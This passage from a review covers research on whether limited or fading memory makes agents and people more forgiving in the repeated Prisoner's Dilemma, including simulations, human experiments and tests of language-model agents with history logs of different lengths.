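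In those simulations, longer memories helped only rules that used the order of the partner's moves. Stewart and Plotkin's agents benefited even though they ignored the order, possibly because they also counted their own moves. An agent that does this can respond to a partner's defections according to how often it has defected against that partner, much as cumulative reciprocity does.

These results don't rule out a peak at 5 to 10 periods. Glynatsi and colleagues only tested memories of up to three rounds, and in that range a longer memory might also help in Horvath and colleagues' network. The populations also differ. Agents on the network deal repeatedly with the same few neighbours and learn from what those neighbours have seen, while agents in the other two models can meet anyone.

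### Which records should an agent drop?

An agent with limited memory may keep complete records of some partners and none of others. In *Iterated Prisoners Dilemma with limited attention*, Çetin and Bingol (2014) simulated 100 agents that could each remember M partners. Some always cooperated and the rest always defected. Agents agreed to play with strangers but refused anyone they remembered as a defector. An agent whose memory was full had to forget someone to remember a new partner.

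Cooperators had the greatest advantage when agents forgot only cooperators, and the least when they forgot only defectors. Random forgetting fell in between. Agents play with strangers just as they play with known cooperators, so forgetting a cooperator doesn't change an agent's behaviour, but forgetting a defector leads the agent to treat that defector like a cooperator. If agents refused to play with strangers, remembering cooperators would be more useful than remembering defectors.

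Memory worked in this model by leaving defectors with fewer partners. Suppose half the agents are defectors and each pair meets five times on average. Çetin and Bingol's formulas then give a cooperator about 750 points regardless of how much agents remember, because it scores 0 whether a defector exploits it or it refuses to play. A defector earns about 1,500 points if nobody remembers anything, but only about 300 if everybody remembers everyone.

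Remembering defectors is still the better policy when cooperators sometimes defect and defectors sometimes cooperate. In *Getting recommendation is not always better* (Cinar and Bingol, 2019), each type did so 10% of the time. Cooperators that forgot other cooperators before defectors earned more than the population average once they could remember about 30% of the population. Those that forgot at random, or forgot defectors first, had to be able to remember more than half.

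Turker and Bingol (2021), in *Forgiveness is an Adaptation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Memory*, found that this ranking reversed when agents with different forgetting policies played in the same population. They gave agents 21 different probabilities of cooperating, from 0 to 1, and tested six policies for choosing whom to forget. When all 126 agents used the same policy and could remember less than 75% of the population, cooperators again did better by forgetting the most cooperative partners first than by forgetting the worst defectors first. When the population included all six policies, agents that forgot the worst defectors first consistently did best, and those that forgot the most cooperative partners first did worst.

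Turker and Bingol explain the success of forgetting defectors by the same trap that Görkem and Bingol describe. A partner that cooperates 95% of the time may defect in its first game, and an agent that never forgets will then never play with it again. In support of this, cooperators using several of the policies did better when they could remember 90% or 95% of the population than when they could remember everyone and so never forgot anybody.

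This explains why second chances can help an agent, but not why the ranking depends on what other agents do. One likely reason is that an agent that remembers a defector and refuses to play with it helps every cooperator by lowering the defector's score relative to theirs, but gives up a game itself. In a mixed population, agents that forget defectors play more games and still benefit from the refusals of others. Agents that mostly defected also did better when they forgot defectors, which fits this explanation because they too gained by playing more often.

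The payoffs may exaggerate the advantage. In Çetin and Bingol's model, an exploited agent scores 0, so it loses nothing by playing with a defector instead of refusing. But a trading agent that ships parts and never gets paid is worse off than one that declined the trade.

Turker and Bingol call forgiveness an adaptation, but their agents neither reproduce nor copy each other, so the simulation can't show whether forgetting defectors would spread. If agents copied the policy that worked best for an individual, they might all end up forgetting defectors, even though, with limited memories, cooperators did worst when every agent did this.

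### Evolving a forgiving rule

Forgiveness can also evolve when all the agents have equally little memory. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* tests 26 rules, each with at most two internal states, in a game where players take turns and sometimes make the wrong move. A rule called Forgiver wins in most runs. It cooperates until its partner defects, defects once in response, and then cooperates again even if the partner has defected a second time.

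Two Forgivers return to cooperation within three rounds of an accident, while two tit-for-tat agents have to wait for another accident. When cooperation costs 1 and gives the partner 3, each of two Forgivers earns about 175 points in a game, compared with 105 for each of two tit-for-tat agents. An agent that always defects can exploit Forgiver every second round, but it earns only 148 points, so defectors can't spread in a population of Forgivers.

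The simulation started from many random mixtures of the 26 rules. At a benefit of 3, 77% of these ended in a cooperative alliance in which Forgiver made up about 83% of the population and tit-for-tat only 4%. Another 18% ended with everyone playing grim trigger, and 5% with everyone always defecting. Forgiver's success depends on cooperation being valuable. At a benefit of 2, 52% of the starting mixtures ended with grim trigger winning and 33% with a mixture led by Forgiver. At a benefit of 5, 93% ended with Forgiver's alliance winning. Noise makes error correction necessary but also makes the cooperative outcome less likely.

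Grim trigger and tit-for-tat also need only two states, so Forgiver's advantage comes from its rule, not from a shorter memory. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) makes a similar mathematical comparison between grim trigger and a rule that differs only in forgiving first-round defections. When the game is long and mistakes are rare, even a small share of the more forgiving agents can take over. A first-round mistake ends cooperation between two grim-trigger agents for the rest of the game, but not between two of the more forgiving agents.

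Agents also need some memory of their own payoffs to judge which rules are worth copying. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023) compared agents that knew their average payoff over all games with agents that remembered only the payoff from their last round. The first group cooperated 52% of the time and the second 37% when the benefit of cooperation was three times its cost. These rates rose to 98% and 51% when the benefit was ten times the cost. Better payoff memory also allowed more generous rules to survive, because an agent that remembers only one round may copy a defector that just got a high payoff by luck. Remembering two or three payoffs removed most of the difference.

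### What decides whether forgetting helps

The same loss of memory can raise or lower cooperation, depending on four features of the model.

| Feature | Forgetting tends to help when | Forgetting tends to harm when | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | good partners sometimes defect by accident | only real defectors ever defect | Görkem and Bingol; Çetin and Bingol |
| Decision rule | the agent shuns or punishes a partner for as long as a defection is on record | the agent uses a longer record to punish rare defections more reliably | Görkem and Bingol; Stewart and Plotkin |
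| Population structure | agents on a network remember more than about 10 periods, or other agents still remember the defectors | network memories are already very short, or everyone forgets the defectors | Horvath and colleagues; Turker and Bingol |
| What the agent does after forgetting | it cooperates | it defects | the tit-for-tat calculation above |

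## Do people forgive because they forget?

The case for giving artificial agents a fading memory relies on the belief that people forgive partly because they forget. The evidence for this is weak. In some experiments, people cooperate more when they see less of a partner's past or are less sure of it. In others, people forgive partners whose cheating they probably still remember, and memory errors create false grievances as often as they erase real ones.

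Part of the difficulty is that psychologists who study real wrongs usually measure emotional forgiveness, a fall in the victim's resentment towards the offender, rather than cooperation after a defection. A person can stop resenting a former business partner and still refuse to trade with them, or go on trading while still angry.

### Real wrongs

McCullough, Luna and colleagues (2010), in *On the Form and Function of Forgiving*, looked for the curve that best describes how emotional forgiveness grows after a wrong. A logarithmic curve fitted better than the alternatives they tried. On such a curve, a victim forgives as much between day 1 and day 10 as between day 10 and day 100. McCullough and colleagues noted that forgetting follows a similar course, in which people lose a lot soon after learning something and then less and less.

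Two curves can have the same shape without one causing the other. Anger might cool quickly at first and slowly later even if the memory stayed intact. The same paper's second study also found that people forgave more when they still saw value in their relationship with the offender. This suggests that victims partly weigh what they stand to gain from future dealings, which has little to do with how well they remember the offence.

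In *Forgiving You Is Hard, but Forgetting Seems Easy*, Noreen, Bierman and MacLeod (2014) tested the reverse, whether forgiving makes forgetting easier. They asked 30 people to imagine themselves as the victim in several incidents and to say whether they would forgive each offender. The participants then practised thinking about some of the incidents and keeping others out of mind. Trying not to think about an incident led to more forgetting, but only when the participant had said they would forgive the offender.

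If forgiving comes first, we would expect a link between forgiveness and poor memory even if forgetting never caused anyone to forgive. The study doesn't fully establish this order, because the participants chose which incidents to forgive and may have chosen ones that were easier to forget anyway.

*The emotional impact of forgiveness on autobiographical memories of past wrongdoings* (Fernández-Miranda, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a study from Felipe De Brigard's group, compared people's memories of real wrongs they had and hadn't forgiven. Forgiven wrongs were less painful to recall, but people didn't remember them in noticeably less detail. So the feeling attached to the memory seems to fade while the memory of what happened remains. People rated their own memories, so the study didn't measure how accurate those memories were.

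An artificial agent with a verbatim log could do something similar by keeping the entry for a defection and changing how much the entry counts.

### Do people remember cheats better?

If people remember offences longer than good turns, forgetting is unlikely to lead them to forgive. Some evolutionary psychologists have argued that people are especially good at remembering cheats because being exploited does more harm than missing a chance to cooperate.

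Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens (2011) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*. Each of 126 participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with each of 20 partners, which they knew were programs. Some partners always defected and the others played tit-for-tat. Defectors made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the partners, depending on the group. Ten minutes later, and again after about a week, the participants looked at the partners' faces mixed with new ones. They said whether they had seen each face before and whether it belonged to a cooperator or a defector.

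Most participants remembered the rarer type of partner better, 89% of them when defectors were rare and 93% when cooperators were rare. With equal numbers of each, most remembered both types equally well. The pattern was almost the same a week later. These figures leave out 27 people who had hardly ever cooperated with the tit-for-tat partners, and so had seldom seen them cooperate.

In *Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2017) recount that their group's early studies found better memory for cheats, while later ones gave mixed results. Their explanation is that people remember what surprises them. They remember cheating better when the partner looked trustworthy, and cooperation better when the partner looked untrustworthy. Rare behaviour is also surprising, so this fits Volstorf and colleagues' results.

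In a market where most traders are honest, then, people would remember the cheats best. Cooperators did best under this arrangement in Çetin and Bingol's simulations. But it also means that the offence is among the last things people forget.

In Volstorf and colleagues' experiment, participants continued to treat cooperators and defectors differently after a week. When they played again, they cooperated with the cooperators 73% of the time, about as often as at the end of the first session (71%). They still cooperated with the defectors less than half the time.

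### When people misremember

Tit-for-tat requires remembering a partner's last move, which takes more effort than remembering what kind of partner they are. *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people can remember those moves. The 216 participants watched 5, 10 or 15 simulated partners cooperate or defect at random. Each time a partner reappeared, participants had to recall that partner's last move before seeing a new one. They earned 5 cents for each correct answer.

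With 5 partners, people were wrong 9.5% of the time. With 10 partners they were wrong 22.5% of the time, and with 15 partners 24%. Since a guess is right half the time, an error rate of 24% means that people were guessing on about half the trials. Errors increased with the number of other partners, n, that had appeared since the last meeting. In the two larger groups, the probability of an error was roughly

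1 − 0.92(1 + n)^−0.08

which is 8% if nobody else has appeared in between and 23% after nine others. Like the emotional forgiveness curve, this one climbs fast and then flattens.

People also misremembered cooperative moves and defections at similar rates, 19.2% and 18.8%. A tit-for-tat player with such a memory would forgive about 19% of defections by mistake, but also punish about 19% of cooperative moves. Generous tit-for-tat forgives without punishing anyone who cooperated, so random memory errors are a bad substitute for generosity.

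To see how such errors would affect a population, Stevens and colleagues simulated 99 agents that followed nine rules, including tit-for-tat, its generous and contrite versions, and grim trigger. Each agent played ten rounds with each of ten partners, and rules that scored well spread until only one was left. When the agents misremembered as often as participants who had tracked 10 or 15 partners, always defecting won 83% of the simulations and grim trigger won the other 17%. About 6% of the interactions in the final populations involved cooperation. That share rose to about 13% when the agents remembered as well as participants who had tracked five partners, who made fewer errors.

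The outcome may depend on the starting mix of rules. In a separate analysis, contrite tit-for-tat could resist every other rule on the list at error rates up to 17% if the whole population already used it. Stevens, Woike and colleagues (2018), in *Social contact patterns can buffer costs of forgetting*, later argued that forgetting does less damage when people deal mostly with a few partners than when they meet everyone equally often.

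None of this shows that forgetting makes people more forgiving, because the participants only recalled moves and the simulated agents couldn't adjust their rules to their poor memory. The agents also couldn't tell when they had misremembered. An agent that knows it has forgotten can give its partner the benefit of the doubt, but one with a false memory of a defection retaliates. Stevens and colleagues suggest that people may play tit-for-tat when they remember a partner's last move and switch to another rule when they don't.

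In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Milinski and Wedekind (1998) tested how memory load changes the rules people use. Students played the repeated game either without a break or with a turn of the card game Memory after every round. Most of those who played without a break used Pavlovian rules, and the rest used generous tit-for-tat. The interruptions increased the share who used generous tit-for-tat.

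The change of rule has mixed effects on forgiveness, though researchers often cite it as evidence that a busy memory makes people more forgiving. Basic Pavlov (the all-or-none rule with k = 1) always cooperates after mutual defection and never cooperates after its partner exploits it. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates with the same probability in both situations. A student who switched from basic Pavlov to generous tit-for-tat would therefore become more forgiving after being exploited and less forgiving after mutual defection.

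The forgetful students didn't benefit from forgetting either. Those who kept using complex Pavlovian rules despite the interruptions did worse at Memory but earned more in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stevens and colleagues mention a related finding by Winkler and colleagues that people who better recalled biographical details about their partners earned more when they met those partners in random order.

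*The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) found that extra tasks made people worse at using a strategy when they had to keep revising what they held in mind, but not when they only had to retain it. That makes sense for a game in which each new move by a partner replaces the last. Again, the finding is that people played less skilfully, which isn't the same as forgiving more.

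### Showing people more or less of the record

Researchers can limit what people know about a partner's past behavior more easily than they can shorten people's memories. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, did this with 368 university students in groups of eight. The students played at least 150 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the program paired every student with a random, anonymous member of the group, so nobody could tell from memory who their partner was. The screen showed what the two of them had done in their last L meetings, where L ranged from 0 to 4 depending on the group. Each player earned 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector earned 3 points and the cooperator earned 0.

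This experiment tests a history window rather than a memory that fades. That makes it more relevant to artificial agents, many of which also get their history through a window.

Cooperation began at about 50% in all five conditions. It fell to about 10% when students saw no history. When they saw one to four past meetings, it dipped, recovered and ended above 50%. Over the second half of the game, cooperation was highest, at about 60%, when students saw two meetings. Ma and colleagues report that this was significantly higher than with none or four. They don't report a significant difference from one or three, so the evidence for an optimum at exactly two is weaker than the title suggests.

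The collapse at L = 0 is the largest effect in the experiment, and it is evidence against a simple link between forgetting and forgiveness. Students who saw no history had no offence to hold against their partner, yet they mostly defected. They also had little reason to cooperate, since a partner who couldn't recognise them couldn't reward them for it.

Most students reacted to the record in a similar way. Between 70% and 80% of them usually cooperated with partners who had cooperated in most of the displayed meetings, and usually defected against the others. Ma and colleagues describe the chance that such a player cooperates with another player of the same kind as

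(n/L)^(aL) × (1 − s^L)

where n is the number of displayed meetings in which the partner cooperated, a = 0.0969 and s = 0.3001.

The first factor is the penalty for the partner's past defections. For a given proportion of defections, the penalty grows with L, because the researchers think several bad memories outweigh the same number of good ones. With L = 4, for example, a partner with two cooperative moves on record gains 13 percentage points from one more but loses 18 from one fewer. The second factor covers the temptation to cheat a partner with a spotless record. Students sometimes cheated such partners, but less often when the record was longer.

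The table gives the formula's values for every possible record.

| Defections in the partner's displayed moves | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| 1 | 0% | 80% | 86% | 89% |
| 2 | – | 0% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | – | – | 0% | 58% |
| 4 | – | – | – | 0% |

For a fixed number of defections, the chance of cooperation rises with the length of the record. A player who can see only one defection always retaliates, but the same defection lowers the chance of cooperation only slightly when the record also shows three cooperative moves. Glynatsi and colleagues' agents spread their punishment over a longer memory, with much the same effect. The formula makes cooperation less likely on a longer record only when the number of defections also grows. For example, the player cooperates 80% of the time after one defection in two meetings and 76% of the time after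 two in four.

This also explains why the formula can favour a middle length. Displaying two meetings instead of one makes a player much less likely to cheat a cooperative partner. Adding a fourth meeting hardly changes this because little cheating is left to prevent, but the penalty for a mixed record keeps growing with each meeting added.

The formula summarises average behaviour rather loosely. Ma and colleagues put it into an evolutionary model alongside players who always cooperate and players who always defect, then chose a and s so that the model's cooperation rates matched the experiment's. With two adjustable numbers and only four conditions that had any history, a good match was fairly easy to get. The formula also gives zero forgiveness whenever every displayed move is a defection, but students sometimes started cooperating again from that position.

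The experiment's most direct evidence on recovery comes from cases where the whole record on screen consisted of defections. In these cases, students who saw one meeting returned to cooperation significantly more often than students who saw two, three or four. Ma and colleagues conclude that a longer memory makes cooperation harder to re-establish.

Another possible reason for the difference is that the students with longer records were in worse relationships. A pair with four defections in a row on screen has been feuding for some time and is more likely to include someone who always defects, whereas a pair with only one may have got on well until then. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to take pairs with the same past and show some of them one meeting and others four.

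Four meetings was also the longest history anyone saw, which with seven possible partners covers about 28 rounds of play on average. The fitted model predicts that cooperation keeps falling as histories grow beyond two meetings, but its equilibrium is stable only if aL is less than 1, which rules out any L above 10. The model therefore can't be used to predict what would happen with a log of 50 or 100 entries. Horvath and colleagues' network simulations also peaked at a middling length, but at 5 to 10 periods. Ma and colleagues suspect that people in social networks would also do best with more than two.

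### When the last move grows hazy

In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues (2024) had participants rely on their own memory, as people usually do outside the laboratory. The 83 participants saw their partner's face but no record of past moves. Each played 180 rounds, with one partner at a time from a group of up to five. New partners joined in about a tenth of the rounds, and either side could end the relationship after about a fifth of the rounds.

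Participants believed that they were playing with the other people in the room, but their partners were programs. A program became more cooperative if the participant cooperated, but its mood also rose and fell in a cycle that the participant couldn't influence. It could therefore become uncooperative even if the participant kept cooperating.

Participants cooperated in 57% of rounds and copied their partner's previous move in 70%. As their group grew, they cooperated more and copied less. Zajkowski and colleagues considered two explanations. Larger groups might make people more generous. Alternatively, people in larger groups might be less sure what a partner last did, because more rounds pass between their meetings, and so fall back on their usual tendency, which for most was to cooperate.

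In their model of the second explanation, a participant who last met a partner d rounds ago has a confidence of

(1 + k^d)/2

in their memory of that partner's move. If k = 1, memory is perfect, and if k = 0, it is no better than a coin toss. The average estimate was k = 0.638, which gives a confidence of 82% if the pair met in the previous round, 63% after three rounds and 51% after ten. The less confident the participant is, the less the partner's last move affects the decision, and the more the participant's own default disposition shows.

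Using the average estimates, and leaving out a further term for how the participant expects the partner to behave, we can calculate that a player in this model cooperates 21% of the time with a partner who defected in the previous round, and 53% of the time if the defection was ten rounds ago. Fading memory makes the player more forgiving, but it also weakens gratitude. After a partner cooperates, the player cooperates 83% of the time when the move is fresh and 54% when it is ten rounds old. Whether forgetting increases cooperation overall therefore depends on how often partners have defected and on the player's default.

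Zajkowski and colleagues compared six versions of the model. Lower scores mean better predictions.

| | No memory | Perfect memory | Fading memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size has no effect of its own | 16,499 | 14,296 | 13,777 |
| Group size has its own effect | 16,481 | 14,310 | 13,788 |

The winning model scored 13,777 and the runner-up 13,788, where lower is better. This 11-point gap is only slightly more than the 8 points that the researchers count as meaningful. Both models include fading memory, which beat perfect memory by about 500 points, so the close result only leaves some doubt about whether larger groups also make people more generous.

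That larger gap is good evidence that people relied less on a partner's last move as more rounds went by. It doesn't show that they had forgotten the move, because nobody tested their memory. They may have remembered an old defection and decided that it no longer mattered much. Zajkowski and colleagues accept that their design can't rule this out, though they think it less likely. They also scanned the brains of 26 participants and found that estimated forgetting correlated with activity in areas involved in recognising faces and retrieving memories. But those estimates came from the same model, so the scans don't independently measure what people had forgotten.

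Cooperation rose with group size but fell slightly as the gap since the last meeting grew, which only partly fits the paper's explanation. If people fall back on cooperating when their memories are hazy, they should have cooperated more after longer gaps. Part of the fall may come from the 23 participants who defected more often than they cooperated. They cooperated less after longer gaps, as the model predicts for people whose default is to defect.

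### Forgiving a cheat one still remembers

If people could forgive only by forgetting, they would keep punishing every partner whose offence they remembered. In the last of their three experiments, Bell and colleagues had 33 students play with 24 partners, half of whom cooperated and half cheated. The students then played with the same partners again, along with some new ones. Before the second game, the researchers told half the students that chance had determined the partners' earlier behaviour and asked them to ignore it.

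Bell and colleagues estimated how often students reciprocated a partner's earlier behaviour, and how often they cooperated otherwise. Students without the extra information reciprocated cheating in an estimated 35% of cases and cooperated in 49% of the remaining cases, so they cooperated with a known cheat about 32% of the time (0.65 × 0.49). For students given the information, the estimates were 7% and 55%, so they cooperated with known cheats about 51% of the time, treating them almost like strangers.

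Bell and colleagues think it implausible that the instruction erased the students' memories, because the students had only just met the cheats and people are bad at forgetting on demand. More likely, the students remembered who had cheated but no longer thought it predicted what would happen next. GPT-4 responded similarly when its prompt mentioned that its partner could make mistakes.

Feelings may be slower to change than choices. Bell and colleagues describe an earlier study by Suzuki and colleagues that used the same instruction. Participants kept rating former cheats as less trustworthy, but the old cheating had no clear lasting effect on whether they invested money with a partner. In the terms used for real wrongs, they forgave in practice before they forgave emotionally.

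People can therefore forgive without forgetting, and the evidence that forgetting also makes them forgive is mostly indirect. The strongest support comes from Zajkowski and colleagues' model, in which a weaker memory makes an old defection count for less. Even in that model, the benefit depends on people realising their memory is unreliable and tending to cooperate when in doubt.

A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Participants would meet partners again after gaps of different lengths, and half the participants would rely on memory while the other half saw the partner's last move on screen. If people forgive only because they forget, those who see the move should be as hard on an old defection as on a recent one. If they are easier on the old one, people are discounting a grievance because of its age, even though they still remember it.

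## Do language-model agents cooperate less as their log of past moves grows?

In most tests so far, language-model agents cooperate less as their log of past moves grows. The decline depends on the model and the game, and most models don't show it in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. A longer log can reduce cooperation only if a model cooperates less with a partner that has defected before, so knowing how models react to a single defection helps explain the effect.

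### How models respond to one defection

The best-known unforgiving model is GPT-4. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, it played ten rounds with a program that defected in the first and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that one defection. Renaming the moves, changing their order, and giving payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points did not change the result.

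GPT-4's defection may not have been retaliation. GPT-4 knew how many rounds there would be, which in theory removes any reason to cooperate. When told in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which earns the most against such a partner. It started cooperating again in round 3 when told that its partner could make mistakes.

Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each play 100-round games against programs that defected at random at a fixed rate. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in published experiments, and were especially forgiving when the program defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

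Forgiveness did not benefit the models in these games, because the programs' moves did not depend on what the models did. With the usual payoffs, a player facing a program that defects in 20% of rounds averages 2.4 points by always cooperating and 4.2 by always defecting. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 therefore lost points by tolerating defections.

Fontana and colleagues also tested whether the models could read their logs by asking, for example, what a player had done in a given round or how often it had cooperated. The models answered most of these questions with 80% to 100% accuracy. Llama 2 did much worse at counting moves and points with an earlier prompt that left out the running point totals, so a model with a complete log can still miscount the defections in it.

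The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites both studies on how forgiving models are, although the models in them are now several generations old. Pal and colleagues questioned five newer models. The table shows how often each one forgave and which standard rule its answers most resemble. The last column is calculated from those answers, assuming that two copies of the model play each other, one of them defects by accident, and nothing else goes wrong.

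| Model | Cooperates after only its partner defected | Cooperates after both defected | Closest rule | Recovery, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | Forgiver | never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 42% | Pavlov, with some chance | about 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | grim trigger | never |
| GPT-5 | 0% | high | between Pavlov and Forgiver | about 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 56% | generous tit-for-tat | about 4 |

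(Pavlov and Forgiver both cooperate after mutual defection, so the calculation assumes that GPT-5 always does.)

Claude's result is surprising because two Forgivers recover within three rounds when players take turns, but here both players move at the same time. After agent A defects by accident, B retaliates while A cooperates, then A retaliates while B cooperates, and they keep alternating like two tit-for-tat agents. GPT-5 never forgives a lone defection, yet two copies of it recover sooner than two copies of Llama. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5 defects again 46% of the time. When it does, its partner retaliates in the same round, and both cooperate in the next.

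With two rounds of history instead of one, the models changed in different directions. Claude became harsher, since it now also punished a defection from two rounds back. GPT-5 became more forgiving in one situation. If it had exploited its partner and the partner had then exploited it, it was willing to cooperate, much as contrite tit-for-tat accepts a punishment it has earned. Llama was willing to cooperate unless its partner had exploited it twice in a row. (The same sentence in the paper also lists Llama among the models that always defect after being exploited in the last round, so its account of Llama contradicts itself.)

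Adding one sentence to the prompt could completely change a model's rule. "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defect almost always, and "Think about fair outcomes" moved all five models towards Forgiver. The forgiveness results in the table therefore apply to a model only under a particular prompt.

Other tournaments also found clear differences between models. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes one in which researchers at King's College London and Oxford gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the full history in every round. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, matched models against 240 classical strategies and found them generous but quick to respond to provocation. The models adapted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy mid-game.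 A model that gave every round of a long log equal weight would be slower to adapt, but an experiment would have to vary the length of the log to measure its effect.

### From no history to 80 rounds

Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds seven open models could see, using windows of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. In each game, two or three copies of the same model played one another. The prompt included everyone's moves and the agent's payoffs within the window, a stated 99% chance of another round, and an instruction to maximise total payoff in the long run. The agent reasoned in up to 500 words and then chose a move. They ran each combination of model, game and window three times.

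The paper describes games with a 1% chance of stopping after each round and a cap of 500 rounds. At that rate, only about one game in 150 would have reached the cap. But the paper also reports 378,000 records of reasoning, which is exactly 7 models × 4 games × 9 windows × 3 runs × 500 rounds. So it seems that every game ran to 500 rounds, and the agents were only told to expect a 99% chance of continuing after each round. If so, the longest window covered less than a fifth of a game.

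The models played four games:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 200 and mutual defection 100. A lone defector gets 300 and its partner gets nothing. These payoffs leave more room for forgiveness than the usual ones, since Molander's formula allows an agent to forgive half of all defections instead of a third.
- In the Public Goods Game, each of three players has one point to keep or pay into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally, so a player who pays in a point gets only half of it back.
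- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. If not, both receive the lower claim, plus 2 for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
- In the Trust Game, mutual cooperation pays 10 each and mutual defection 4 each. One player can get 20 by defecting against a cooperator. The other would get only 6, so it has no reason to defect unless it expects its partner to.

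Cooperation fell with longer windows in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues classify the other 10 as immune, meaning cooperation stayed at 95% or more. This is true only for windows of two rounds or longer, and even then cooperation dipped to 90.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the Trust Game. The table shows cooperation rates, in percent, for six of the combinations.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
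|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
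| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Public Goods Game | 11.2 | 100 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 97.9 |

In the 18 combinations where cooperation fell, the median drop between a two-round and an 80-round window was about 39 percentage points. The drops ranged from 3 points for Mistral-7B to 85 for GPT-OSS-120B, both in the Trust Game.

The effect depended heavily on the game. Cooperation fell for six of the seven models in the Trust Game and for five each in the Public Goods Game and the Traveler's Dilemma, but for only two in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game that most research on forgiveness uses. One of those two almost entirely stopped cooperating, while the other, Mistral-7B, still cooperated 85% of the time with an 80-round window.

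The log length at which cooperation drops differs between models. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 85% with three rounds in the log to 36% with five, and changed little beyond ten. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the Trust Game didn't drop until the log reached somewhere between 5 and 20 rounds. Gemma's cooperation declined more gradually.

A model's behaviour in one game also does not reliably predict its behaviour in another. Llama 3.3 70B was the most forgiving model in Pal and colleagues' test after a single defection, and it almost always cooperated in Liu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma. But in the Trust Game, its cooperation rate fell from 100% with a one-round history window to 51% with two rounds and 7% with 80.

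### Logs with nothing to forgive

Most of the ten stable combinations don't test whether a long log makes a model unforgiving. In seven of them, cooperation was at least 99.8% with every window of one round or more. The agents almost never defected, so a longer window only showed them a longer list of cooperative moves. These results show that the models rarely defect first, but not how they would respond to a defection.

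The other three combinations are more informative because the agents kept cooperating at high rates despite some defections. In the Public Goods Game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated in 97.9% of moves with an 80-round window. That window holds 240 moves by the three players, so on average about five were defections. The other two combinations were Qwen in the Trust Game and Llama-4-Scout-17B in the Traveler's Dilemma.

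Liu and colleagues did not add noise, so defections happened only when a model chose them, although the models' answers were partly random. If the program had reversed one move in a hundred, a typical 80-round window in a two-player game would have contained one or two accidental defections, and the seven untested combinations would have been real tests of forgiveness.

Pal and colleagues' direct games have the same limitation. Their five models saw the whole history of each game. When the prompt said there would be at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round, so none had a defection to forgive.

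Where cooperation fell, we can't tell from the overall rate whether agents started more conflicts or took longer to end them. A few of the models' written explanations suggest slower recovery. In the Trust Game, a Gemma agent with a two-round window switched to cooperation to try to break the pattern after its partner had defected, while one with an 80-round window gave its partner's consistent defection as the reason not to change. In the Public Goods Game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent with a 20-round window decided to cooperate only after both other players had done so, but if all three copies set that condition, none would cooperate first.

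These are selected examples, and a count of how often agents cooperated after a defection at each window length would be stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues also looked for the cause by editing the log, pairing agents with different windows, removing the reasoning step and retraining one model.

The averages also hide large differences between runs. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time in the Traveler's Dilemma with a 40-round window, with a standard deviation of 47 points. With three runs, that is roughly what we would expect if one run cooperated almost always and the other two almost never. A long window seems to make the first rounds more important, because any pattern that forms early stays visible to the agents. With this much variation, three runs are too few to estimate the average precisely. The falls of 70 points or more are hard to attribute to chance, but some of the smaller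 ones in the Traveler's Dilemma could be partly due to it.

### A hundred agents that can walk away

Unlike the agents in Liu and colleagues' games, those in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) could choose their partners. All 100 ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and moved around a square map with sides of 500 units and opposite edges joined. In each of 500 steps, an agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone within 50 units and could move up to 20 units.

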